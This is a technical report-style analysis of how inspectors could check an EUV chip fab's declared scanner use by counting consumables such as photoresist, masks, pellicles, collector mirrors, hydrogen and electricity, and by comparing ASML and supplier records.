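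EUV pellicles are also expensive enough for the spending to show up in a fab's accounts. Each costs more than 60 million won, or about $42,000, according to an estimate reported by TrendForce, while one for an older scanner costs at most about a million won. At $42,000 each, the reference fleet's 2,400 pellicles would cost about $100 million a year. In 2024 a broker quoted by Asia Business Daily had put the price at only 20 to 30 million won, so spending alone would be a poor measure of how many pellicles a fab buys.

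Supply from FST could soon cover several large fabs. In April 2026, an analyst at Yuanta Securities put its capacity at 5,000 to 6,000 nanotube pellicles a year, according to Asia Business Daily's Korean-language article *에프에스티, ArF 펠리클 지배력 기반 EUV 확장 기대* (2026). Customers had not yet approved the product for mass production. If each pellicle lasted 5,000 passes, that capacity would protect 25 to 30 million passes a year, enough for about two fleets like the invented one.

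The number of suppliers matters less if a chipmaker makes its own pellicles. TSMC is converting its old Fab 3 in Hsinchu to make them, according to SemiWiki. In mid-2024, TSMC reported dramatic improvements in its in-house designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. Pellicles that TSMC makes for its own use would not appear in another company's sales records.

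In-house production could also spread. Canatu's *EUV pellicles* advertises reactors and licences that let a customer grow its own nanotube membranes, and FST already holds such a licence. An inspector would then have to monitor the pellicle factory as well as the fab. The inspector could monitor a reactor's output, but a membrane that fits in a briefcase is easier to divert or stockpile than a 40-kilogram mirror.

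### Masks follow designs

A mask for an EUV scanner is a six-inch square plate with the same kind of mirror coating and ruthenium cap as a collector. A patterned absorber on top blocks the light wherever the chip design requires a dark area. Each design needs one mask per EUV layer, so a chip with 20 EUV layers needs 20 masks.

The same mask set can print 20,000 wafers or 200,000, so the number of masks is only loosely connected to wafer output. In the extreme case, if the reference fleet makes one product and each scanner prints a single layer all year, 20 masks are enough for either the declared 12 million passes or the true 18 million. If the fleet makes 50 products, it needs 1,000 masks for the same output. Busy products need duplicate masks because two scanners cannot use the same mask at once, but a fab can usually run an existing duplicate for longer before it needs another.

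Counting masks would indicate volume only if masks wore out, and they wear mainly from cleaning. A mask without a pellicle collects particles until the fab removes it and washes it with aggressive chemicals. Chen summarises three studies of the damage. TSMC researchers found in 2025 that oxygen from the cleaning process diffuses through the ruthenium cap and forms silicon dioxide underneath, which makes the surface peel where no absorber covers it. Samsung found in 2015 that a standard acid mixture could change the width of the absorber lines after as few as 10 cleans.

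Micron's 2025 study, the most thorough, tested how well masks printed after repeated cleaning. A single clean changed the line width and edge profile of a newer type of absorber. After ten cleans, some vulnerable two-dimensional patterns had lost much of their tolerance for errors in focus and dose. Fabs already print such patterns with little margin, so they would probably have to retire a mask in that condition.

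### Testing the estimate of two masks a year

Chen estimates from these results that a fab must replace a mask about twice a year if the mask needs cleaning every two weeks, or about every 20,000 wafers, and survives ten cleans. Those figures work out to a life of 20 weeks, or 2.6 replacements a year, for a mask that prints 10,000 wafers a week without a break.

Few masks reach 200,000 passes. If a fab starts 5,000 wafers of a product each month, each of the product's masks makes 60,000 passes a year and would take more than three years to reach that number. The customer may well have moved on to a new design by then.

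The figure of ten cleans is also uncertain. Micron's most sensitive patterns degraded at that point, and simpler patterns should last longer. In an older experiment, researchers cleaned a mask 33 times and found almost no loss of printing quality, although patterns were coarser then. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Wafers between cleans | Cleans a mask survives | Wafers per mask | Masks a year, 500,000 passes | Masks a year, 60,000 passes |
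|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (SK Hynix, one particle a day) | 10 | 14,000 | 36 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 (at each pellicle change) | 10 | 50,000 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 (ASML target) | 10 | 100,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 20,000 (Micron) | 10 | 200,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 20,000 (Micron) | 33 | 660,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The second row is for a fab that cleans the mask whenever it changes the pellicle. Chen expects pellicle lifetime to decide how often fabs clean their masks. He also cites a warning from Samsung that a pellicle may interfere with the hydrogen that helps keep the mask clean, so a protected mask could need more cleaning than a bare one. If so, pellicles that last only 5,000 wafers would make masks wear out faster, and the pellicle and mask counts would both rise with volume. That is the most favourable case for a monitor, but it would no longer hold with the longer-lived pellicles that the industry is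 working on.

Chen's "twice a year" is therefore a fair estimate for a heavily used mask in the most delicate layers, but too high for most others. At 200,000 wafers per mask, the reference fleet would wear out 60 masks a year at its declared use and 90 at its actual use. If the fab also introduced 50 new designs that year, it would need another 1,000 masks for them, so the total would rise from 1,060 to 1,090, a 3 percent increase that nobody would notice.

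A fab that introduced only five designs would go from 160 to 190, a 19 percent rise that is at least worth asking about. Inspectors would do better to count only replacements, since a replacement has the same pattern as the mask it replaces. They would need the mask maker's records to do this.

### Mask shops and blanks

Those records often belong to the chipmaker. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make their most advanced masks in their own mask shops. Slides from KLA, an American maker of inspection machines, describe the steps a mask goes through. A supplier coats a glass plate and inspects it several times. The mask shop writes the pattern, then inspects, repairs and cleans the mask, fits a pellicle if the customer wants one, and inspects it again before shipping. The fab checks the mask on arrival and at intervals while it is in use. Every step leaves a record, but when one company owns both the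 mask shop and the fab, only the plate supplier's records come from outside that company.

The *mask blank*, the unpatterned plate with its mirror coating, is therefore the best place to get an outside count. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, have supplied nearly all EUV blanks. *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process* (Tsai and Kuo) reports that Samsung planned to bring in Korean blanks as early as the second quarter of 2026 to depend less on Japan. TSMC's 2024 annual report lists blanks among its research subjects, and if TSMC began making them, the record of its blank supply would also be in-house.

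Each blank makes at most one new mask, so shipments set an upper limit on the number of masks a chipmaker can have produced. The limit is loose because some blanks go to experiments and some fail inspection. Suppose a mask shop turns 80 percent of its blanks into usable masks, and the fab needs 1,060 masks a year for its declared passes. The shop would order about 1,325 blanks. If undeclared passes wore out 30 more masks, the order would rise to about 1,360, but it would rise as much if the shop's success rate fell to 78 percent. Blank shipments therefore could not show that a known fab was running its scanners more than it declared.

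EUV mask blanks could help to find an unknown EUV fab. Older scanners use transparent masks, so an EUV blank has no use outside EUV lithography, and every EUV fab needs blanks even if it does without pellicles. A shipment to a country with no declared EUV scanners would need explaining. However, a small secret fab making one chip design might need only a few dozen blanks, and that many could go unnoticed in a supplier's normal scrap.

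### Using masks to check layers and products

Masks are more useful for checking the other numbers in a declaration. A chipmaker could declare all 18 million passes but hide wafers by claiming that each one had 30 EUV layers when it had 20. It would then declare 600,000 wafers and print 900,000. An inspector could ask to see the mask for each of the 30 layers. The chipmaker could make ten dummy masks per design for about $3 million, but comparing the masks with a finished chip should expose the dummies.

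A mask also shows what kind of chip the fab is printing, which can't be learned from counting worn parts. An inspector could see from the outlines, without studying the circuits, whether the field contains one or two very large chips or dozens of small ones. The very large chips are more likely to be AI processors. Chipmakers guard their masks closely, so even this limited access would require some negotiation.

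ASML's High NA scanners will complicate these checks. They use the same six-inch masks but print only half the usual field at a time, so a chip that fills a full field needs two exposures that the fab stitches together. If the two halves have different patterns, the layer needs two masks, each printing half the chip. A monitor who didn't know this could mistake a 20-layer chip for one with more layers. *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* (Shilov, 2026) reports that four companies support a larger mask that would make stitching unnecessary. ASML and TSMC (2026) announced that a pilot line for 12-inch masks is due by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033, so inspectors would have to allow for both kinds of mask for some years.

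## Hydrogen, photoresist and electricity

Every wafer pass needs photoresist, though a fab can print without a pellicle. Before each exposure, a coating machine beside the scanner spreads a new film of this light-sensitive liquid over the wafer. Each pass takes one coat, whether the dose is 20 or 45 mJ/cm² and however worn the collector is. Working scanners also use hydrogen and electricity, but much of that use probably continues while they wait for wafers.

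### How much resist a pass takes

The coating machine drops resist onto a spinning wafer, and the rotation spreads it. EUV resist costs much more than the resist for older scanners, so chipmakers try to use less of it. The TSMC patent *Method and Apparatus for Coating Photo Resist over a Substrate* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe that changes the wafer's speed at least four times while the nozzle is open. The recipe cuts resist use to between 0.35 and 0.65 cubic centimetres a wafer.

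The finished film is typically 30 to 50 nanometres thick, or about 0.003 cubic centimetres over a whole wafer. The rest of the dispensed liquid is solvent that evaporates or resist that flies off the edge. The amount a fab buys per pass therefore depends mostly on how well it spreads the liquid. The table applies the patent's range to the reference fleet.

| Resist per coat | Litres a year at the declared 12 million passes | Litres a year at the true 18 million |
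|---|---|---|
| 0.35 cm³ | 4,200 | 6,300 |
| 0.5 cm³ | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.65 cm³ | 7,800 | 11,700 |

Resist use per pass varies by 30 percent either side of 0.5, so a fleet that makes 18 million passes at the low end uses less resist than one that makes 12 million at the high end. A 30 percent error also made it uncertain that the reference fleet would be detected from its collectors.

But a chipmaker can cut the amount per coat only so far. In one set of the patent's trials on bare silicon, 0.4 cubic centimetres covered the wafer and 0.3 did not. In another set, 0.5 was enough and 0.4 was not. If the chipmaker declares 0.5 a coat, it has 6,000 litres for all 18 million passes, or 0.33 a coat, which is close to the point of failure. If it declares 0.6, it has to cut only to 0.4, which worked in one of the two sets.

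Inspectors could check the declared amount by weighing a bottle of resist before and after a few hundred wafers are coated. They would have to come unannounced, because a chipmaker could otherwise switch the whole fab to a recipe that uses more resist for the day. The patent describes a server that can send a coating recipe to many machines. Inspectors would also need to allow for test wafers and for the resist lost when a fab flushes pipes and changes filters.

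### Who makes EUV resist

Three Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) and Shin-Etsu Chemical, make nearly 85 percent of EUV resist by volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. They reformulate it for each new generation of chips, running hundreds of test cycles with the chipmaker.

A fab therefore cannot easily turn to a supplier the monitor doesn't know about. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019), a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, describes how a chipmaker chooses a resist. The chipmaker screens samples, asks the maker to refine the best ones, which can take weeks or months, and then spends several more months testing the result in full production. Even a nominally identical formula from another company has to go through all of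 that production testing.

The makers' sales records could show how much resist the fab bought and which processes were busy. Dinesh Bettadapur, who runs the resist developer Irresistible Materials, told Semiconductor Engineering that no single formulation suits every type of device and layer. A monitor could compare the litres of each formula with the passes declared for the layers that use it. But the number of formulas would not give the number of layers, because a fab may use one resist for several similar layers, with a different amount per coat on each.

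Customs records used to be another way to check photoresist use. In 2018 more than 90 percent of South Korea's imported photoresist came from Japan, so most of a Korean fab's supply crossed a border. But TOK and Shin-Etsu already have plants in Taiwan, JSR plans to open one there as early as 2028, and in late 2025 TOK announced one in South Korea. JSR also expected to start mass-producing a tin oxide resist in South Korea during 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly plan to use it on some memory layers. Resist made in the same country as the fab would not appear in trade figures, so the monitor would have to get the numbers from the makers.

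### Shelf life

Photoresist spoils, so it is harder to stockpile than mirrors. Goodman and colleagues report that industry analysts put its shelf life at three to six months, and that chipmakers typically buy it in small quantities and keep little in reserve.

A 2019 trade dispute offers evidence of how much a chipmaker can store when necessary. In July 2019, Japan began to require an export licence for each shipment of photoresist to South Korea. Experts quoted in The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history* said some Korean chipmakers had up to four months' stock of the restricted materials. South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged $25 million a month in 2018, then rose to $45 million in July 2019 and fell to $29 million in August. Goodman and colleagues consider stockpiling a possible explanation.

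Samsung then secured a supply that would last well beyond the resist's supposed shelf life. By late August it had enough resist for the next eight or nine months of EUV production, according to SamMobile's *Samsung secures 6 months' worth of photoresist amid trade restrictions* (2019). The logistics company DHL describes a reported purchase of up to ten months' supply of one resist from a company in Belgium. Samsung may have arranged staged deliveries, or resist may keep for longer than the analysts thought. Makers specify a shelf life of more than six months for many ordinary resists.

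Even a strict six-month limit would allow more than six months of cheating, because a fab can rotate its stock. Suppose a fab with the reference fleet hides 4,500 litres before monitoring begins, six months' supply at its true rate of use. It adds its declared deliveries to this stock and always uses the oldest bottles first. At 0.5 cubic centimetres a coat, it uses 750 litres a month and receives 500. The stock shrinks by 250 litres a month and lasts 18 months, and the fab never has to use a bottle more than six months old.

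In those 18 months the fleet would make 9 million undeclared passes, enough for 450,000 wafers. That is a serious breach, but 30 hidden collectors would cover five years rather than 18 months. Inspectors could also read the dates on the bottles in the coating machines. A fab that kept only a few weeks' stock would have no reason to use five-month-old resist.

### Resist that arrives as a vapour

A count of liquid resist would miss wafers that a fab coats with dry resist. Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking machines, sells a process called Aether that deposits a metal-oxide resist from vapour. It uses five to ten times less raw material than liquid resist, according to EE Times Asia's *Lam Research, Entegris, Gelest Collaborate to Advance EUV Dry Resist Technology Ecosystem*. The chemicals come from Entegris and Gelest, not from the three Japanese companies.

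If the reference fleet used dry resist for a third of its 18 million passes, it would buy only as much liquid resist as the monitor would expect for 12 million passes. The monitor would therefore also have to count the chemicals used in the dry process, with a separate figure for the amount needed per pass. The deposition chambers for dry resist are hard to hide from an inspector inside the fab.

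### Hydrogen

The hydrogen that keeps tin off the collector also carries heat out of the light source. *The Semiconductor Industry's Most Important Tool Goes Green* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) describes another stream that flows between the mirrors and the wafer to keep resist vapour off the optics. *Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography* (Bailey, 2023), written for the British vacuum-equipment maker Edwards, gives a total flow of about 600 litres a minute, measured at ordinary pressure. At that rate, a scanner with the gas always on would use about 28 tonnes a year, and the reference fleet about 570 tonnes.

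The hydrogen flow seems to depend on whether the scanner is on, and hardly at all on how many wafers it prints. Bailey calls it a "steady state continuous flow". *Understanding the integrated vacuum challenges of HVM EUV Lithography* (Engerran, 2021), also from Edwards, describes a scanner that signals to its pumps when the hydrogen is off, and pumps that switch between a standard flow and a high flow for flushing out particles. None of these settings corresponds to a gap between wafers. A fab might turn the gas off during a long shutdown, but if it leaves the tin stream running through shorter idle periods, it almost certainly leaves the hydrogen on too.

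In that case the reference fleet uses the same 570 tonnes at 60 percent utilization as at 90. If the fab turned off the gas whenever a scanner was idle, the fleet would use about 340 tonnes at 60 percent and 510 at 90, but the monitor would still have to know how much of the gas the fab reused.

Most fabs have burned the hydrogen after one use. Edwards now sells a system that recovers it, and *Closing the loop in chip manufacturing* (2026), from its parent company Atlas Copco Group, gives a recovery target of around 80 percent. The system takes gas from the light source, where the flow is largest and cleanest. A catalyst splits the hydrogen into protons and electrons. An applied voltage drives the protons through a membrane that blocks most other gases, and they recombine with electrons on the other side. The system then removes water from the hydrogen, mixes it with a fresh supply and sends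 it back to the scanner. It does not recover the smaller flow from around the wafer, which resist vapour may have contaminated.

Bailey puts hydrogen recovery at 70 to 80 percent, so a fab has to replace 20 to 30 percent of the hydrogen it uses. A fleet that ran at 90 percent utilization and recovered 80 percent of its hydrogen would therefore buy as much as one that ran at 60 percent and recovered 70 percent, even if both turned off the gas whenever they were idle.

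Scanner upgrades increase hydrogen purchases. Bailey says in imec's *Edwards' new Hydrogen Recovery System reduces costs, risks, and environmental impact* that existing scanners use more hydrogen as their performance improves.

One advantage of hydrogen for a monitor is that a fab can hardly stockpile it. Without recovery, the reference fleet would need about 1.6 tonnes a day, and Atlas Copco Group mentions sites that receive trailers of liquid hydrogen daily. A drop in deliveries might help confirm that a fab had shut down its scanners, but a fab can also make hydrogen on site, and other chipmaking machines use it.

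### Electricity

A pass on an NXE:3800E took 5.5 kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation*. That was down from 5.9 in 2024, but ASML had aimed for 5.1. At 5.5 kilowatt-hours a pass, the reference fleet would use 66 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year for its declared 12 million passes and 99 GWh for its true 18 million.

The real gap would be smaller because an idle scanner still uses power to run its pumps and cooling, and probably its droplet generator. At 220 wafers an hour, 5.5 kilowatt-hours a pass works out to about 1.2 megawatts during production. That is close to the 1.3 megawatts in ASML's *A sustainability mindset*, an older estimate that includes cooling, which made up much of the total.

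TSMC's energy-saving work gives a rough idea of how much power a scanner draws on standby. TSMC worked with its suppliers on a system that adjusts the power of EUV scanners to production demand. The system cut the power a scanner draws at a given moment by 44 percent but cut its annual energy use by only about 8 percent. If both percentages refer to the same normal draw, the scanner was in its low-power state about 18 percent of the time and still drew 56 percent of normal power. Before the change, a waiting scanner may have drawn nearly as much as a working one.

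The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that a scanner at full capacity uses 5.5 GWh and makes 1,000,000 passes a year.

| Power drawn while idle | Fleet's electricity at the declared 60 percent | At the true 90 percent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 GWh | 99 GWh | 50 percent |
| 56 percent of working power | 91 GWh | 105 GWh | 16 percent |
| Same as working power | 110 GWh | 110 GWh | none |

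The chipmaker decides when to use the low-power state, so it could make a busy fleet look less busy than it is. A fleet running at 90 percent utilization with the power-saving system would use 105 GWh, less than the 110 GWh used by a fleet at 60 percent without it.

### Finding the scanners in a fab's electricity bill

A monitor without a meter on each scanner would have to work from the whole site's electricity purchases. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the company's total energy use as 30,990 GWh. The 33 GWh gap in the simplest version of the calculation is about 0.1 percent of that.

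The gap is larger relative to a single fab. EUV accounts for about 10 percent of a fab's electricity, according to Bits&Chips' *Shining brighter*, so a site whose scanners used 66 GWh would use about 660 GWh in total, and the scanners' extra 33 GWh would add 5 percent. But the undeclared wafers would also increase the power used by the fab's other machines. TrendForce reports that production machines use 46.1 percent of TSMC's electricity and supporting systems use the rest. If the supporting systems drew constant power and the machines drew power only in proportion to wafers, 50 percent more wafers would raise the site's consumption by about 23 percent.

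A 23 percent rise would not be easy to see, because the energy used per wafer varies. TSMC's published energy use per wafer layer, which counts layers from all its scanners, ranged from 25.9 to 40.5 kilowatt-hours between 2021 and 2025. The highest figure is 1.56 times the lowest, a larger ratio than that between the reference fleet's true and declared passes. These figures are averages across old and new factories, and a single fab that kept making the same products should vary less. A monitor would still have to rule out a new product or a change in the cooling plant before treating a rise as evidence of undeclared wafers.

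An electricity meter on each scanner would exclude the rest of the fab's power use. It would have to cover the laser, pumps and cooling equipment on the floor below, some of which may serve several scanners. Readings taken every second might show when individual wafers were exposed, if the laser draws less power while the scanner moves and swaps them. If the laser keeps firing between exposures, as proposed in the Cymer patent, the readings would be nearly constant and would mainly show when the machine was on.

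A chipmaker could not stockpile the 33 GWh needed for the undeclared passes in advance, because a battery the size of a shipping container holds roughly 5 MWh and it would need about 6,600 of them. It could, however, generate the power itself. Spread over a year, 33 GWh is a constant 3.8 MW, and TSMC generated more than 25 GWh with solar panels in 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to meter any generators on the site as well as the grid connection.

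### Ranking the supplies

Photoresist is probably the best supply to count, because it is the only one whose consumption follows the number of passes regardless of dose, and because a hidden stock runs out fairly soon. The table ranks the supplies for a typical fab.

| Supply | What its consumption follows | How a chipmaker could hide extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Passes | Use less per coat, or use dry resist |
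| Collectors | Passes and dose | Swap them later |
| Pellicles | Passes and dose, on masks that have them | Print without them |
| Electricity | Partly passes, partly time switched on | Save power when idle, or generate it on site |
| Droplet generators and tin | Time switched on | No need to hide anything |
| Hydrogen | Time switched on | No need to hide anything |

Collectors rank above pellicles because every scanner needs a collector. At a memory fab with a pellicle on every EUV mask, pellicles would rank higher, since a monitor could compare pellicle counts every month. Droplet generators rank above hydrogen because they fit only EUV scanners and few firms make them. A monitor can learn something about passes from electricity use, but only with a meter on each scanner and a reliable figure for standby power.

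Resist would also help a monitor interpret the collector count. A chipmaker could try to explain its extra collectors by overstating its dose, but it would still need a coat of resist for each of its 18 million passes.

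## Who makes, repairs and records the parts

A worn collector mirror can go back into a scanner after a repair firm cleans or recoats it, whereas most of the photoresist a fab buys ends up as waste. A monitor who counted only new mirrors would therefore miss the repaired ones. The monitor would also need ASML's help, because ASML issues the spare parts, employs the engineers who fit them and receives data from the scanners. Some American officials already distrust what ASML tells them about its scanners, so ASML's word might not settle a dispute about how much a chipmaker uses the scanners.

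### From factory to scanner and back

ASML buys about 80 percent of the parts and materials for its machines from other companies. One specialist in collectors is optiX fab, of Jena, Germany. Feigl and colleagues described in 2013 how the firm coated and repaired collectors, and credited teams at Cymer, ASML and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOF. Other firms may do this work now.

ASML says its own engineers handle parts once they reach a fab (The Economist, *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, July 2026). Chipmakers' staff may do some of the routine jobs. TSMC's patent on refilling droplet generators describes the weekly maintenance in enough detail to suggest that TSMC's own staff were involved, at least on older scanners. Even so, ASML and the fab should each have a record of most installations.

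Worn parts go to a repair centre. Data Center Dynamics (2025) lists centres in South Korea, Taiwan, Beijing and Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, and three in the United States, in Wilton (Connecticut), San Diego and Vancouver (Washington State). The Beijing centre replaced an older Chinese one. If ASML is right that China has no EUV scanners, the Beijing centre should be repairing only parts for older machines.

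ASML set up the regional centres because sending parts back to its factories is slow and expensive (Middleton, 2023, *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra*). In 2023 it aimed to repair only 10 percent of parts locally by 2025, so most parts probably still crossed a border. ASML requires a repaired part to meet the same standard as a new one. It saved €781 million in 2022 by reusing service parts.

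ASML and its supplier VDL have also developed a way to retrieve, dismantle and drain the buckets that collect liquid tin from the light source. Inspectors could weigh these buckets without entering a fab, but they would learn little about wafer passes from the weight if the buckets collect both the droplets the laser misses and the tin that drains off the vessel walls.

### Why factory shipments understate the supply

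ASML reports that in 2025 it reused 90 percent of the parts returned from customers and its own factories, up from 88 percent in 2024. That met its target for the year, although Middleton had given the 2025 target as 95 percent. The rate covers all of ASML's machines, most of which are not EUV scanners, and leaves out parts that customers never send back. The rate for collectors could be very different.

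If repairers saved 90 percent of worn mirrors, an average mirror would go into a scanner about ten times before being scrapped. The reference fleet should need 12 mirrors a year for its declared passes, of which 1.2 would be new. It actually needs 18, of which 1.8 would be new, so the undeclared use would add only 0.6 mirrors a year to the factory's output. If repairers saved 93 percent, the 18 mirrors would include 1.26 new ones, almost the same number as expected from the declared passes at 90 percent.

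A monitor who counts every mirror that enters the fab, new or repaired, avoids this problem but has to know what kind of repair each mirror has had. Feigl and colleagues found that the damage occurs only in the top section of the coating, so a repairer can restore the top and keep the rest, which brings the mirror back to about 90 percent of its original reflectivity. Replacing the whole coating loses no reflectivity. In their example, the mirror reflected 39.8 percent of the light with its first coating and 43.8 percent with its second.

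The type of repair matters a lot for the count. At the 2021 rate of wear, a fully recoated mirror, like a new one, exposes about 780,000 wafers at a dose of 30 if the fab swaps it at 60 percent of its original reflectivity. A mirror restored to only 90 percent reaches that point after 600 gigapulses instead of 800 and reflects less light throughout, so it exposes about 550,000.

| Mirrors the fab receives | Mirrors a year for the declared 12 million passes | Mirrors a year for the true 18 million |
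|---|---|---|
| New or fully recoated | 15 | 23 |
| Only the top of the coating restored | 22 | 33 |

An honest fleet would use 22 partly restored mirrors a year, and a cheating fleet would use 23 fully recoated ones. These repair methods are from 2013, and ASML may have settled on one of them since. If it still uses both, the monitor would need to know the starting reflectivity of every mirror delivered.

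The repair centres could supply that figure. Middleton writes that ASML learns how each part works and ages by repairing it and qualifying it for reuse, so its engineers probably already measure how much reflectivity a worn mirror has lost. Inspectors at the repair centres could take the same measurement, and chipmakers might prefer this to having inspectors in their fabs. The inspectors would still miss any mirror that a fab sent to a coating firm of its own choosing.

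### What ASML knows about each scanner

ASML almost certainly knows how many wafers each scanner exposes. Its 2023 conference slides gave the number of machines that had exposed more than 500,000 wafers in each year, which would be hard to work out without a figure for every machine. Fomenkov's slides gave the reflectivity lost per gigapulse on individual scanners in customers' fabs, so ASML has also had pulse counts and mirror measurements. With those records it could calculate how many passes a collector lasts for each model, which would take an outside monitor years of observation.

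It is less clear how the wafer counts reach the company. ASML told officials in Washington that it is in constant contact with its scanners, but this contact may show only whether a machine is running normally. ASML also says its support engineers use AI to diagnose machines in the field. The counts may arrive through that constant contact, engineers may collect them on visits, or customers may report them.

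There is some evidence that ASML does not get all its usage data directly from its machines. When it estimates their energy use, it relies on customer surveys for the share of time they spend in production and idle, and its engineers check the figures every two years. ASML would have little need to ask customers if it had free use of every machine's log. But the survey also covers older kinds of machine, which may send back less data.

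Chipmakers would object to ASML handing over any of this. A fab's customers could use its utilization to judge how strong demand is and roughly what each wafer costs to make, and then bargain for lower prices. ASML sells to rival chipmakers and would lose their trust if it disclosed one's figures to another. The 2023 slides do not identify the busy machines' owners, and ASML's accounts mention only "certain customers". An agreement would probably have to limit what the monitor could pass on and oblige chipmakers to consent.

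Parts counts are less sensitive than logs because the number of mirrors a fab has used reveals its approximate output but almost nothing about its recipes. A log could reveal the dose and exposure time for every layer of a new chip, which a rival would value highly.

### Whether service fees follow use

If ASML charges more for busier scanners, its invoices are another record of use. ASML's *Financial performance*, from its 2024 annual report, suggests that it earns more from them. Sales of service and upgrades rose 15.6 percent that year, to €6.5 billion, which ASML attributed to more installed machines and higher utilization at some customers. Higher utilization could raise sales because contracts charge by the wafer, or because busy machines need more repairs and ASML bills for each one.

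The accounts do not separate the two causes. ASML had shipped 181 EUV scanners by the end of 2022, and it recorded sales of 53 more in 2023 and 44 in 2024. The 2024 sales enlarged the EUV fleet by about 19 percent, which could explain much of the rise. ASML also earns service revenue from a much larger number of older machines. *Lithography systems* (heise online, 2026) reports €2.5 billion from maintenance and upgrades in the first quarter of 2026, also with no split between EUV and the rest.

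One fab's invoices would be much more informative than company totals, provided the fee depends on wafers. If half of the year's bill for the reference fleet's declared 12 million passes were a fixed sum and the other half a charge per pass, the bill for its true 18 million passes would be 25 percent higher. Neither company could easily distort the figure alone, because ASML would want to charge for every pass and the chipmaker would refuse to pay for passes it had not made. Together they could distort it, for instance by moving the charge for the undeclared passes into the fixed sum.

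### What agreement between logs and parts would prove

If ASML gave a monitor the wafer counts from the reference fleet's logs and a list of the parts it had supplied, and both fitted 12 million passes, this would be good evidence that the chipmaker had not tampered with its scanners' counters. Even if the counters had missed the extra passes, those passes would have worn out six more mirrors, which ASML's list would include unless the chipmaker had obtained mirrors elsewhere or changed them later than usual.

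A match between ASML's logs and its parts list would be no evidence that ASML was honest, because if it were willing to falsify the logs, it would falsify the parts list to fit. Suppose the monitor thinks each record has a 5 percent chance of being false. If the records are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.25 percent. If ASML would falsify both or neither, that chance is 5 percent, and the second record gives the monitor no more assurance than the first alone.

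A parts list is easier to check than a log, however, because other people also handle the parts. The table lists the records a monitor could request and what falsifying them would require.

| Record | Who holds it | Who would have to take part in a falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner logs | ASML and the chipmaker | ASML, for its own copy |
| Parts issued and returned | ASML | ASML |
| Fab's stockroom records | Chipmaker | The chipmaker |
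| Service invoices | ASML and the chipmaker | Both |
| Records of suppliers and coating firms | Those firms | The firms, as well as ASML |
| Customs declarations | Customs authorities | The exporter, and usually the importer |

A monitor who distrusted ASML could start by comparing its list of recoated mirrors with the coating firms' records. If the firms had recoated 18 mirrors from the reference fleet and ASML had listed 12, the monitor would need an explanation for the other six. The comparison would work only if the firms knew which fab each mirror came from or at least recorded its serial number. The check would be weaker if ASML did the coating in its own workshops.

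### Customs records

Customs authorities hold the main records outside the industry, but exporters supply most of the information in them. If ASML described a collector as something else, a customs officer would be unlikely to notice without opening the crate. The importing country receives a separate declaration, usually from the chipmaker or its agent, so a false description would require both companies to cooperate or one of them to miss it.

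Published trade statistics are too coarse to track EUV parts. The international customs code for parts of chipmaking machines covers every kind of chipmaking machine, so a collector is counted with a replacement valve for an etching tool. A monitor would need individual customs declarations with part numbers, which countries normally keep confidential.

Parts repaired locally also don't appear in customs records. If the reference fleet sent all its worn mirrors to a centre in its own country, and the centre repaired 90 percent of them, only about two of the 18 mirrors the fleet uses each year would cross a border. ASML is expanding its regional centres to save time and money, so customs data will probably become less complete.

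### The dispute over a scanner in China

Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, published on 19 June 2026, reports ASML's response to US Commerce Secretary Lutnick's concern that an EUV scanner had reached China. The company argued that its scanners are the size of a school bus, that it makes few of them, and that they need constant upkeep by its own employees.

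Upkeep is a fairly strong reason to doubt that a stolen scanner would be working. The machine would need a new droplet generator every month or so, and its owners would need people who could install one and realign the source.

But an outsider could not check this from ASML's sales. If the tin stream runs all the time, the 314 scanners in use need about 2,750 to 3,900 generators a year, and one hidden scanner would raise the total by 0.3 percent. Finding it would require matching every generator to the scanner that received it. ASML could do that, but its own honesty was in question.

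The argument also does not rule out a non-working scanner, and Chinese engineers could learn a great deal by taking one apart. Some of the necessary expertise is already outside ASML's control. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, although it had not yet produced a working chip.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, could test how much scanners depend on their maker. It would stop ASML from providing maintenance, software updates and spare parts for its machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese fabs are thought to run more than 300 of the affected DUV machines. Critics of the bill expect Chinese chipmakers to take their scanners apart, modify them and copy them. If those machines kept running for years without ASML's support, the argument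 that scanners depend on their maker for upkeep would look weaker, although EUV scanners have more parts that wear out quickly.

The dispute also concerned parts. Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent China special equipment for transporting EUV scanners and components that could be used in them. They refused to show the evidence, saying it was too sensitive. In *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Shah, Dey and Peverieri quote the company's denial that it had shipped any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

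The accusation and the denial could both be literally true. Middleton writes that ASML designs parts to work across different systems, and a part that fits both DUV and EUV scanners could be used in an EUV machine without being specially designed for one. Transport equipment is not used in a machine. ASML may not have intended these gaps, since it offered the statement as a denial of the officials' claims. An agreement that relied on parts counts would need a list of the parts that fit only EUV scanners, including collectors and droplet generators.

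The Economist found that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole ASML scanner had reached China, but that some thought related components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML's own shipping records would not show components that arrived this way. Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to build a scanner from spare or scrap parts. Even if that is right, smuggled parts could help engineers design their own.

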